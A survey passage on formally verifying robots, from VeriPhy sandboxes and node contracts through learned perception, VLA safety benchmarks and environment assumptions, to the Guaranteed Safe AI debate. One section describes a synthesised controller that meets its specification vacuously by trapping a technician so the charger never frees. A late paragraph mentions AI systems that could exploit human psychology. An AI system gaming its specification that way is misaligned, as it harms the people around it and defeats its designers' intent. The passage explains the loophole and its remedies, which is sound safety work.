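VeriPhy starts from a dL theorem about a hybrid program and ends with machine code, with a proof for each step. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues demonstrate it in *VeriPhy* (2018) on a small robot whose controller sets the speed *v* directly. Their model allows any speed up to the maximum *V* when the distance *d* to an obstacle is at least ε*V*. Otherwise the robot must stop.

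"Any speed up to *V*" is not yet a program. The engineer therefore supplies an ordinary controller, which needs no proof, and VeriPhy generates a sandbox around it. In each cycle, the sandbox does the following:

1. It gets a proposed speed *v*⁺ from the controller.
2. It accepts the proposal if *v*⁺ = 0, or if *d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*. Otherwise it sets the speed to zero.
3. It sends the speed to the motors and reads the sensors again.
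4. It checks that the new distance *d*⁺ and the elapsed time *t*⁺ fit the model, which requires *t*⁺ ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*⁺). If they don't, it reports a violation and hands over to unverified emergency code.

The sandbox handles rounding by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit integers. The result of a comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If a calculated distance lies between 1.30 and 1.32 m and the threshold is 1.3075 m, the result is unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot. The sandbox is written in CakeML, whose compiler comes with a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program. Together, these proofs show that the robot stays in a safe state as long as the sandbox reports no violation and doesn't run out of memory.

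The guarantee still depends on several unproved parts:

- the cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code in total, and the definitions that people translated by hand from one prover to the other;
- a hand-written parser and the software that solves real arithmetic;
- the separation between the sandbox's memory and the controller's;
- the sensor and motor drivers. The proof also treats sensor readings as exact, although the test robot's distance sensor could be wrong by up to 3 cm.

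The motor driver matters most for the late stop message. After a stop command, *v* is zero, so the distance check in step 4 becomes *d*⁺ ≥ 0. If the driver only puts the command in a ROS queue and reports that it has finished, the robot can keep driving without triggering an alarm until the measured distance falls below zero. The check on *t*⁺ doesn't catch this, because it measures the sandbox's cycle time rather than the time the command takes to reach the motors.

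Bohrer and colleagues tested the sandbox on a robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. One controller was designed to jump to full speed near an obstacle, and the sandbox overrode it. The robot stopped about 2.6 cm from the obstacle. Each cycle took 180–220 ms, mostly because the distance sensor's driver was in Python. Every cycle would have violated the delivery robot's 100 ms limit. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists follow-up work on a wider range of models and on robots that follow waypoints.

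### Contracts between nodes

A proof for each node doesn't by itself show that the nodes work together. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give each ROS node a contract, which consists of an assumption *A* about its input *i* and a guarantee *G* about its output *o*. The contract means

*A*(*i*) → ◊*G*(*o*),

where ◊ again stands for "eventually". Their simplest rule combines nodes in a row. For two nodes, it has four premises:

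- *A*₁(*i*₁) → ◊*G*₁(*o*₁), the contract of node 1;
- *A*₂(*i*₂) → ◊*G*₂(*o*₂), the contract of node 2;
- *o*₁ = *i*₂, so node 2 receives what node 1 sends;
- *G*₁(*o*₁) → *A*₂(*i*₂), so whatever node 1 guarantees is acceptable to node 2.

The conclusion is *A*₁(*i*₁) → ◊*G*₂(*o*₂). If the input to node 1 is acceptable, the guarantee of node 2 eventually holds.

The delivery robot's detector and controller could have these contracts:

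| | Detector | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera delivers an image | The distance *d* is at least 0 |
| Guarantee | It publishes a distance *d* ≥ 0 | It commands *brake* if *d* ≤ 1.31 m |

The rule applies, so if the camera delivers an image, the controller eventually responds to the published distance as its guarantee requires. If the detector's programmer instead uses *d* = −1 to mean "nobody there", the detector's true guarantee no longer implies the controller's assumption, and the proof fails. The engineer then learns about the mismatch before the robot starts braking in empty corridors. Neither contract guarantees that the published distance is correct.

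The contracts also don't solve the problem of the late stop message. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a brake command that arrives 0.3 s late still satisfies the contract. Luckcuck and colleagues leave precise timing to a later stage of development. For a limit of 0.1 s, the engineer could allow 0.03 s for the detector, 0.03 s for the controller, and 0.04 s for the messages, including the one to the motors, but the middleware would then need a contract too.

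Other rules cover branches, joins and loops. The rule for joins assumes that a node's outputs persist, so that a node with several inputs has them all available together. That assumption is reasonable for a battery reading but risky for a distance. If a robot is moving at 2 m/s, a distance reading half a second old can be wrong by a metre even if the obstacle stands still. Luckcuck and colleagues apply the rules by hand and omit the soundness proofs because they consider the rules simple enough to be obviously sound.

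### Four methods for one rover

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues had already divided a robot's verification among several tools in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020). Their agent, written in the BDI language Gwendolen, drives a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover between three waypoints and skips any with high radiation. The agent model checker AJPF can check only agent programs, so they used other methods for the rest of the system.

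| Part of the rover | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | After ordering a move to waypoint A, the agent eventually believes that it is there |
| Interface between agent and environment | Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Nodes that pass commands to the wheels, arm and mast | CSP and FDR | A node that sends a goal eventually receives a result |
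| Messages in the running simulation | Runtime monitors | If wind speed and radiation are both below 5, the environment counts as "fine" |

Cardoso and colleagues report verified properties and no faults. They worked entirely in simulation and assumed the battery always had enough charge. They did not combine the results into a theorem about the whole rover. The formal models helped them choose what to monitor, and one monitor checks assumptions of the Dafny model while the simulation runs. They leave a formal link between the methods to future work.

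Results that seem to fit together may not. The CSP verification guarantees that the wheels' client node receives a result, but that result can report failure. To conclude that the rover reaches waypoint A, an engineer must also assume that the move succeeds. The environment conditions also differ slightly between the Dafny model, which tests for a wind speed below 5, and the published part of the monitor, which tests for a speed of up to 4. The two tests agree for whole numbers but not for a wind speed of 4.5.

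### Why shared variables need a shared meaning

In a later simulation by Luckcuck and colleagues, a wheeled rover called Jackal inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear store. "At waypoint 4" has at least three meanings in this study:

- In the navigation node's contract, the node has received a command to move there and the localisation node reports the rover at that position.
- For the agent, it means believing both that it was going to waypoint 4 and that the navigation software has reported success.
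- In the navigation tests, it means that the rover's true position is within 25 cm of the goal.

The navigation tests show how far the running software can diverge from the verified model. In 47 trips, the rover stopped on average 21.4 cm from its goal. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that the node meets its contract because this average is within the tolerance, but in the worst trip the rover missed by 43 cm. They also report a standard deviation of 4 mm, which can't be right, because the worst trip would by itself make it more than 3 cm.

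The agent's *inspect* command has a similar problem, because it doesn't name a waypoint. An agent that skipped waypoint 4 could still satisfy the property "it eventually inspects" by inspecting waypoint 5. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and also checked a version of the property based on the agent's beliefs about its inspections.

Another of the agent's guarantees has different meanings in the printed contract, in AJPF and in the monitor. It is supposed to require the rover to go to the exit if radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. The printed formula requires the rover to leave if waypoint *i* + 1 doesn't exist, but it applies to every natural number *i*, not only the number of the rover's current waypoint. Since the store has no waypoint 101, the case *i* = 100 requires the rover to drive to the exit at all times. The AJPF version refers to waypoint 12 and has the intended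 meaning, while the corresponding monitor checks only the radiation. A successful AJPF check therefore doesn't show that the agent satisfies the printed contract.

Suppose AJPF proves that the delivery robot eventually believes *at charger*, and a proof using a battery model shows that the robot charges whenever *at charger* is true. These results can be combined to show that the robot eventually charges, but only if the agent's condition implies the battery model's condition. If the belief allows an error of 25 cm and the charging contacts allow 2 cm, the robot may stand beside its charger until the battery is empty. An engineer could define *at charger* for both the agent and the battery model as "within 2 cm of the contacts, according to a measurement no more than 0.1 s old", and then show that the navigation node reports success only when this is true.

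*Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) makes part of this link formal by using shared events. For a skill such as *goto*, the model of task execution and the model of the functional components synchronise on events such as *success*, *failure* and *interrupted*. Each event happens in both models at once, so *goto* can't succeed in one model but not the other. An engineer can also start with a very abstract functional model and later replace it with a more detailed one that uses the same events. Sharing events doesn't ensure that *success* means the robot is touching its charging contacts, which is still a question of grounding.

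## Learned perception and control

An engineer can define *at charger* as a distance in centimetres, but *person ahead* is harder to ground, or link to the physical condition it stands for. The formula G(*person ahead* → *brake*) requires the robot to brake whenever *person ahead* is true. A neural network sets that truth value from a camera image, and nobody has a complete specification of which images show a person. An engineer can measure how often the network's output matches human labels on 100,000 images, but the result does not guarantee that the network will classify the next image correctly.

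Three kinds of error can separate the symbol from the world.

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The detector takes a kneeling technician for a cupboard | The robot assumes that she won't move, and may accelerate until she is 1.3 m away instead of 3.0 m |
| Wrong measurement | The detector reports a person at 1.6 m who is at 1.4 m | The robot brakes too late |
| Omitted category | The designers collected images of people standing and walking, and somebody has fallen to the floor | The test images include no such case, so even a perfect test score doesn't reveal the fault |

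Symbols for success have the same problem. To ground *delivered*, a robot might use a vision-language model to check whether the parcel is in the right place. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark, FailBench, on which the best of 13 such detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 when classifying the outcomes of robot manipulation. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so random guessing would score 0.5.

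### A margin for distance, none for a miss

A proof can still hold when measurements are wrong if the error has a known limit. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot may accelerate only if the nearest stationary obstacle is more than 1.31 m away. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the engineer raises the threshold to 1.51 m, so that any reading above it guarantees a true distance above 1.31 m. The higher threshold sometimes makes the robot more cautious than necessary, because when a reading is 0.2 m too short, the robot stops accelerating 1.71 m from the obstacle.

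The error from a missed detection has no useful bound. If a detector with a range of 10 m reports 10 m when it finds nothing, missing a person directly in front of the robot makes the reading wrong by almost 10 m. Adding a 10 m margin to cover this error would raise the threshold above any possible reading, so the robot would never move.

Short misses are easier to handle because the engineer can treat them as a delay. If the detector never misses the same obstacle in more than three consecutive images, the robot loses at most 0.3 s, and the threshold becomes 2.32 m, as it did for the late stop message. But this limit on consecutive misses is an unproved claim about the network. If the detector misses the technician because of her dark overalls, it will probably miss her in the fourth image as well.

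### Small networks inside a larger model

In the simplest neural networks, each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. These operations are simple enough that a solver such as Marabou can either find an input that violates a given property of the network or prove that none exists.

*Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds neural networks to RoboChart. It translates each node into a process that waits for values from the previous layer and passes on its own result. The rest of the model exchanges events with the network as it would with any other controller.

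An engineer might want to replace a conventional controller with a network and keep the results already proved about the system. Ordinary refinement is too strict for this. If the old controller outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.4997, these are different events, so the check fails. Attala and colleagues therefore define conformance within a tolerance ε:

*N* conforms to *S* within ε if *N* refines Approx(ε, *S*).

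Approx(ε, *S*) behaves like *S*, except that each output value may differ by up to ε from one that *S* could produce. All other events must match exactly.

Attala and colleagues' example is part of the balancing software for a Segway. The network has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node, and it replaces a controller that responds to an angle error and its change. To compare the two, they divide the range of each input into 100 intervals. The old controller's output never falls as its inputs rise, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound everything in between. Marabou searches each interval for an input at which the network's output is more than ε above the lower value or more than ε below the upper one. It finds none for ε = 0.085, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report how long this took.

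The delivery robot's acceleration ranges from −2 to 1 m/s², so an error of 8.5% of that range is 0.255 m/s². A network with this error might brake at only 1.745 m/s² when the old controller would brake fully, which would raise the threshold from 1.31 m to 1.47 m.

The method needs an existing controller to define the correct output, so Attala and colleagues limit their work to networks used for control rather than recognition. No conventional program correctly computes *person ahead* from an image, so a network that recognises it would have nothing to conform to.

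BehaVerify uses a different method, for networks at the leaves of a behaviour tree. Serbinowska and colleagues run the network once on every possible combination of inputs and store the outputs in a table. The model checker then searches the tree, the table and the environment together. In their experiment, a network steers a drone on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with obstacles in 22 of them. Its inputs are the coordinates of the drone and the goal, so the table has 10,000 rows. They trained two networks, each with a single layer of 1,000 neurons. One reproduced all of its training data and the other reproduced 99.95%.

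| Property | Network with 100% accuracy | Network with 99.95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never enters an obstacle | proved in 0.87 s | proved in 0.95 s |
| The drone always reaches its goal eventually, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | proved in 9.24 s | refuted in 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the less accurate network keeps outputting an action that makes no progress, and the drone stops short of its goal. If the training data covered all 10,000 combinations, 99.95% accuracy would mean five wrong outputs. A test on 1,000 random combinations would miss all five about 60% of the time.

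The results are exact because the table lists the network's output for every possible input. The table therefore grows with the number of possible inputs rather than with the size of the network. On the delivery robot's floor of 1,600 cells, the robot's position and its goal would require 2.56 million rows, and adding one person's position would raise this to 4.1 billion. Even for a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, the number of rows would have almost 10,000 digits. BehaVerify can avoid the table by translating the network's layers into formulas, but Serbinowska and colleagues did not use this option in their experiments.

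### Contracts between perception and control

Since nobody can enumerate the images, another approach leaves the detector outside the proof and states exactly what the proof needs from it. This statement is called a perception contract. For each true state of the world, it gives the set of readings the controller can tolerate.

The delivery robot needs less than a detector that is accurate to 0.2 m everywhere. Let *d* be the true distance, *r* the reading, and *s* the distance above which the robot may accelerate at its current speed. If the robot accelerates only when *r* > *s* + 0.2, the contract can be

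*d* ≤ *s* → *r* ≤ *s* + 0.2.

At 2 m/s, any obstacle within 1.31 m must therefore produce a reading of at most 1.51 m. An obstacle 8 m away may appear at 5 m or at 10 m without violating the contract. Readings that are too short never violate it, although they can make the robot brake unnecessarily.

A theorem prover can show that a robot stays safe if its detector satisfies the contract. Engineers must then test whether the real detector does, and they can concentrate on obstacles within the critical distance, where a missed detection violates the contract. The contract doesn't prevent missed detections, but it gives engineers a specific condition to test. If 1,000 independent tests produce no violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.3% in situations like those they tested.

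### Statistical bounds and exchangeability

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from measured errors, without any assumption about how the network works. An engineer collects calibration data, for example 499 readings for which the true distance is known, and subtracts the true distance from each reading. The engineer takes the 495th smallest of these errors as the bound. The probability that the next reading exceeds the true distance by more than this bound is at most 1%.

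The calibration errors and the error on the new reading make 500 in total. If every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 500. Only the top five ranks lie above the bound, so the new error has a 1% chance of exceeding it. In general, for *n* calibration readings and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the calibration error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

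Exchangeability is the condition that every order of the calibration and operating data is equally likely. It fails if the engineer collects the calibration data by day and the robot drives at night. It also fails if the robot's own behaviour changes what it sees. For example, a robot that drives closer to people after calibration will encounter views that were rare in the calibration data.

Even when the condition holds, a guarantee for individual readings may allow many errors over a whole trip. A five-minute trip contains 3,000 control decisions, so an error rate of 1% per reading would allow about 30 excessive errors. The engineer can get a guarantee for whole trips by treating each trip as one data point and recording its largest error. With 99 calibration trips and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the bound is the largest error recorded on any of them. If the detector missed a person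 at close range on one of those trips, the bound could be close to 10 m, which would describe the detector accurately but be useless for driving.

The 1% is also an average over all trips. If 2% of trips involve a wheelchair user, the bound could fail on half of those trips while the overall rate stayed at 1%. Calibrating separately for each group avoids this, but only for groups the designers thought of.

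### Beliefs with probabilities

A robot can also keep a probability for *person ahead* instead of a single truth value. The semantics must then represent lack of knowledge as well as randomness. Whether a pallet blocks the corridor on a given day is random, but whether somebody is standing behind a closed door is a fact the robot doesn't know, and a sensor reading can change its estimate. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* covers both kinds of uncertainty. Its programming language has an operator for learning from new evidence, which multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the evidence in that state and rescales the results to sum to 1.

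One of its examples is a robot in a circular room with three positions. Positions 0 and 2 have doors, and position 1 is a blank wall. The robot's sensor distinguishes doors from walls and is four times more likely to be right than wrong. If the robot starts with no idea where it is, reads "door", moves forward one position and reads "door" again, its beliefs change as follows.

| Step | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
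|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reads "door" | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Moves forward | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Reads "door" | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The paper's six examples, including this one, come with proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle. The localisation example contains no neural network. The sensor's reliability is given as a ratio of four to one, and the proof shows only that the beliefs follow from that ratio.

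It is harder to establish whether a real detector's successive readings are independent. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that somebody is ahead, and five images in a row show nobody. With the same four-to-one ratio, and treating the readings as independent, the estimated probability of a person falls below 0.1%. If the detector missed the technician all five times because of her overalls, the last four images added no information, and that estimate is too low.

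### Policies that map images directly to motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion commands. It may have no explicit variable for *person ahead*, but researchers can still write a requirement on the robot's motion in temporal logic and check complete runs against it.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 policies in simulation. It expresses eight kinds of requirement in signal temporal logic. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 N, objects that aren't part of the task may move by at most 5 mm, and the robot may tilt a held object by at most 15°. A requirement applies only where it suits the task, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it into a wine rack. The table shows some of the results.

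| Tasks | Policy | Task success | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% |
| Tabletop | GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% |
| Tabletop | OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 22.6% |
| Kitchen | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% |
| Kitchen | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 48.0% |

Each of the 15 tabletop policies with a success rate above 90% broke a requirement in 18–28% of its runs. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but was no safer.

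These rates depend on strict thresholds. A run counts as unsafe if the robot nudges a bystander object by 6 mm. The scenes contain no people. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a requirement, so the requirement may not fit the task. But moderate changes to the thresholds altered the ranking of the policies only slightly. In a small test, a real robot arm also behaved unsafely in 4 of 26 successful runs.

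Training can reduce the violations. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful runs, each pair with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting state. They trained the policy π0.5 to prefer the safe run in each pair. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of runs with violations fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, averaged over three rounds of training, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

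That training teaches one fixed set of requirements. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead give the policy a formula as an additional input, so an operator can change the requirement without retraining. Their policy, also based on π0.5, flies a simulated drone through warehouses to a series of target regions. They compared several training methods on formulas that the policy had seen in training.

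| Training method | Task success | Runs that violate the formula |
|---|---|---|
| No training on formulas | 90.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitation of runs that satisfy the formula | 87.2% | 38.3% |
| Imitation plus a reward for robustness | 68.5% | 23.8% |
| Imitation plus twice that reward | 45.0% | 21.2% |
| Imitation, then preference for satisfying over violating runs | 89.0% | 18.0% |

Rewarding robustness damages task success because the drone keeps earning reward for larger margins after it has satisfied the formula. A delivery robot trained this way might stay 3 m from everyone when the rule requires 0.5 m, and never get through a busy corridor. Preference training only teaches the policy to choose satisfying runs over violating ones. It gave the best result, reducing violations from 50.0% to 25.2% for formulas with new numbers and from 43.2% to 18.0% for formulas with a new structure.

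Wang and colleagues report task success (89.0%) and satisfaction of the formula (82.0%) separately, so the share of runs in which the drone achieved both could be anywhere from 71% to 82%. The formulas restrict only the drone's own coordinates, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy can keep its distance from people it has to recognise.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a temporal logic formula. Its main measure is task success, so the results give little evidence about violations. On a benchmark with chains of five manipulation tasks, the policy completed the whole chain in 62.3% of attempts, compared with 48.6% for a version given ordinary language. A model given formulas but not the special pretraining completed only 30.8%. The formula has an exact meaning, but the network has to learn from examples how to act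 on it, as it does with a sentence.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula outside the learned policy. A vision-language model translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, and a program divides the formula into subtasks, each of which retains the requirements that must always hold. A conventional planner and controller then move the arm, favouring motions with higher robustness, and a monitor reports violations so that the model can replan. On 49 combinations of tasks and constraints, the system completed 80% safely and had a violation rate of 20%. A small VLA policy, SmolVLA, completed 14% safely and had violations in more than half of its runs.

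This comparison exaggerates the effect of the formula. STeP's controller receives explicit object positions, while SmolVLA works from images. SmolVLA was also among the weakest tabletop policies in Fan and colleagues' tests. A fairer comparison is with a similar planner and controller without the formula. In real-robot tests, adding the formula increased safe success in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

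### Assurance from outside, or of the parts

Even the lowest of these violation rates, about 9%, would be far too high for a robot that must not hit people. A proof about the policy itself would be difficult because the π0.5 model that Wang and colleagues adapted has about 2.3 billion parameters, whereas BehaVerify's drone network has about 10,000. Any further training would also invalidate the proof. One alternative is to place the whole guarantee in a separate check on the policy's commands. The theorem for VeriPhy's sandbox, for example, holds whatever policy proposes the commands. Safety filters apply this idea while the robot operates.

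However, the check also needs perception. A laser scanner can measure distances without recognising anything, but a check that uses only distances can't distinguish people from furniture. In the earlier doorway example, the robot can keep a practical speed only if something identifies the doorposts as fixed, and that label could also be wrong.

Some violations also happen too quickly for a check that waits for a measurement. Fan and colleagues found that excessive contact forces in the tabletop runs typically lasted a single control step, with little warning. A check would have to predict the contact from the objects' positions.

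The case for verifying parts of the system is strongest for liveness. BehaVerify's less accurate network never flew the drone into an obstacle, so a collision check would have allowed every command, and the drone would still have stopped before reaching its goal. To show that the delivery robot returns to its charger, an engineer must verify the component that chooses the route or let a verified controller take over when the battery is low. Present tools can verify small networks with a few numerical inputs. Designers may be able to keep the learned parts small by following the approach in STeP, which uses a learned network to propose where to grasp an object and leaves the motion to a planner and controller with explicit goals and constraints.

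The two approaches can apply to different parts of the same robot. A proved stopping condition could limit the delivery robot's speed, a model checker could check its decisions about recharging, and a VLA policy could load the parcels while the robot is parked. Neither the proof nor the model checker would show that the robot recognises a person who has fallen to the floor. The evidence for that would still be a measured error rate, which applies only to surroundings similar to those where it was measured.

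## Environment assumptions and monitoring at run time

The delivery robot's verified stopping condition assumes that it can brake at 2 m/s². Suppose a burst pipe has flooded a corridor, and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It is driving at 2 m/s, slightly more than 1.31 m from a cupboard. The condition evaluates to true, so the controller accelerates the robot for one more cycle.

1. After 0.1 s, the robot is moving at 2.1 m/s and has 1.10 m left.
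2. It brakes as hard as it can, but at 1 m/s² it needs 2.1²/2 = 2.205 m to stop.
3. It hits the cupboard at √(2.1² − 2 × 1.1025) ≈ 1.5 m/s.

The theorem is still true, because it covers only robots that brake at 2 m/s². With 1 m/s² in the same formula, the robot may accelerate only if the cupboard is more than 2.41 m away. An engineer could use the lower figure everywhere, but then the robot would have to keep 2.41 m clear on dry floors too, or slow down to about 1.4 m/s to keep the required distance at 1.31 m.

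### Writing the assumptions down

According to *RoboWorld* (Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), roboticists often have restrictions on a robot's environment in mind but rarely record them precisely. RoboWorld is a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has a formal translation. It is part of the RoboStar framework, which also includes RoboChart and RoboSim.

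A RoboWorld document begins with assumptions about the arena (the area where the robot works), the robot, and other elements such as buildings or obstacles. Mappings then connect these to the events and operations in the RoboChart model. In the document for a firefighting drone, the event *fireDetected* occurs when the drone is within 0.5 m of a fire, and the operation *goToBuilding* sets the drone's velocity to 1 m/s towards the building.

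Omissions have a defined meaning too. If the document gives no starting position, the robot may start anywhere in the arena, so a proof must cover every starting position. If it doesn't mention wind or rain, there is none. The first default is cautious, but the second means that a designer who forgets about the weather gets a result that holds only without wind or rain.

The formal translation is a process that runs in parallel with the RoboChart software. It moves the robot according to differential equations, interrupts the motion when the robot collides with something, and checks at each time step which events should occur. If the document does not specify a value, such as the exact height of the arena, the process allows every permitted value, so one document can describe a family of environments.

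Baxter and colleagues used a RoboWorld document to remove impossible tests for a rescue drone. They had introduced errors into the drone's RoboChart model and obtained 21 traces of incorrect behaviour, each of which could serve as a test. In one trace, the drone finds its target immediately after it starts to move, which can happen only if the target is at the starting point. In the document, the target is at least 1 m from that point. Checks with FDR excluded 13 of the 21 traces for this reason. The method can also remove useful tests if an assumption is too optimistic. For example, if the delivery robot's document included the assumption of full braking force, the method would discard every test in which the robot skids.

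The mappings also contain assumptions about the robot. In RoboStar's *Hybrid ranger*, a document for a small robot that avoids obstacles, the operation *move* sets the robot's velocity to the commanded value, so the robot changes speed instantly on any floor. If the delivery robot's *brake* operation likewise set its velocity to zero, its stopping distance would be zero and no proof could reveal the danger of the flooded corridor. RoboWorld can also set the acceleration, which would let an engineer include the braking force.

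Manufacturers of automated vehicles record similar limits in an operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions for which they designed the system. The delivery robot's ODD might include "dry, level indoor floors", "normal lighting" and "people walking". These terms suit an operator, but the proof depends on a braking force, a detection range and a maximum speed for people. Somebody has to measure the robot's braking on the most slippery floor that still counts as dry. If a freshly polished floor qualifies but the robot brakes there at only 1.5 m/s², the theorem's conditions may no longer hold even though the robot is still within its ODD.

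### Checking a whole family of environments

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may include arithmetic. In 2026, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, used one to check a fixed drone policy against every placement of obstacles and no-fly zones within given ranges. The drone flies towards its destination on a three-dimensional grid, climbs when an obstacle is in the way and sidesteps no-fly zones. If θ is a placement and *X* is a run of at most *K* steps, the solver looks for

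a θ and an *X* such that *X* is a run of the drone in θ and *X* violates the mission requirement.

Any pair it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that no pair exists, the policy works for every placement in the ranges, which simulation could not establish no matter how many placements were tried.

The experiments used one to four obstacles and one to four no-fly zones. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, all 3,643 queries with placements away from the drone's normal route were free of violations, and all 3,526 with placements near the route had a counterexample. A single bad placement is enough for a counterexample, so the second result doesn't mean that the drone always fails near obstacles.

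The first figure gives little evidence about the drone's avoidance routine. In the worked example, every obstacle and no-fly zone has a *y*-coordinate of at least 38, while the drone's route never goes beyond 28, so a drone without an avoidance routine would pass the same check. The listed points on the route are also up to 12 cells apart, although the definitions limit the drone to one cell per step along each axis. If these points are successive steps, the model could miss an obstacle between two of them, because it checks only the drone's position at the end of each step.

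Ul Ain and colleagues deliberately leave out speed, vehicle dynamics and moving obstacles. Their result covers every placement, but it doesn't cover cases like the flooded corridor, where every obstacle is where the model places it and only the braking force differs.

### Satisfying a specification by breaking its assumption

A synthesised robot can satisfy a specification of the form φₑ → φₛ by making the environment assumption φₑ false. Take a simple rule for charging:

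(G F *free*) → (G F *charging*).

Suppose a specification requires a robot to charge again and again, on the assumption that the charger becomes free again and again. The charger is in an alcove with one exit, and a technician is working on it. If the robot parks in the exit, she can't leave, so the charger never becomes free. The assumption is then false, and the robot satisfies the specification without ever charging. A synthesis program may produce this strategy, because it satisfies the specification just as well as one in which the robot waits to the side and charges after she leaves.

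The engineer can repair this specification by changing the assumption to G F(*free* ∨ *in exit*), where *in exit* means the robot is standing in the exit. The robot then can't make the assumption false by blocking the technician, so parking in the exit forever violates the specification. However, engineers have to find every such loophole themselves.

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) presents a general algorithm that produces only strategies under which the environment can always still satisfy the recurring assumptions made about it. This rules out a strategy that parks the robot permanently in the exit. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

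Assumptions about single steps need to be handled differently. A plain implication lets the robot violate its own requirements now if it can force the environment to violate an assumption later. The specification can instead require the robot to meet its requirements at least until the environment has violated an assumption.

None of these remedies specifies what the robot should do if the technician stays, because the specification still holds vacuously then. The designer can add a requirement for that case, such as calling an operator after waiting ten minutes.

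### The dispute over proofs and the world

Brian Cantwell Smith opens *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith argues that every computer system acts on the world through a model of it. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both rely on such a model, so the proof can't establish that the model fits the world.

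James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a theorem about an abstract algorithm can be certain, but a program running on a machine is a physical process. He said that predicting what that process will do requires premises about cause and effect, which only observation can support. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that he had misrepresented their field.

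The flooded corridor supports both Smith and Fetzer, since no derivation could have revealed the robot's braking force there. But the proof still reduces how much engineers must observe. They can measure a few quantities directly, such as the braking force and the time between decisions, instead of testing the robot's approach to obstacles at every combination of speed and distance.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) revived the question for advanced AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that these systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model that describes the system's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the system against the specification. The certificate holds relative to the world model, so they accept Smith's point. To limit this weakness, they also require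 the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them, meaning that it includes more possibilities than can really occur. For example, a model that allows the delivery robot to brake at any rate from 1 to 2 m/s² over-approximates its braking on wet and dry floors.

They also argue that tests depend on assumptions about the world as much as proofs do. If an automated car drives a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The usual 95% upper bound would be about three per million.) That conclusion applies only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to automated cars.

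Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs could at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour in the physical world, over short periods. He also accused supporters of expecting to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, so the aim is a quantifiable bound rather than zero. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection about models, because a 0.1% bound on collisions calculated for dry floors is as unreliable in the flooded corridor as a bound of zero.

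*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later and longer defence, presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asked how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This is the hardest question for the proposal. A collision proof can treat a person as an object that moves at no more than 1.5 m/s, although with this crude model the robot needs 3.0 m of clear space instead of 1.3 m. No comparable limit is known for what might persuade a person.

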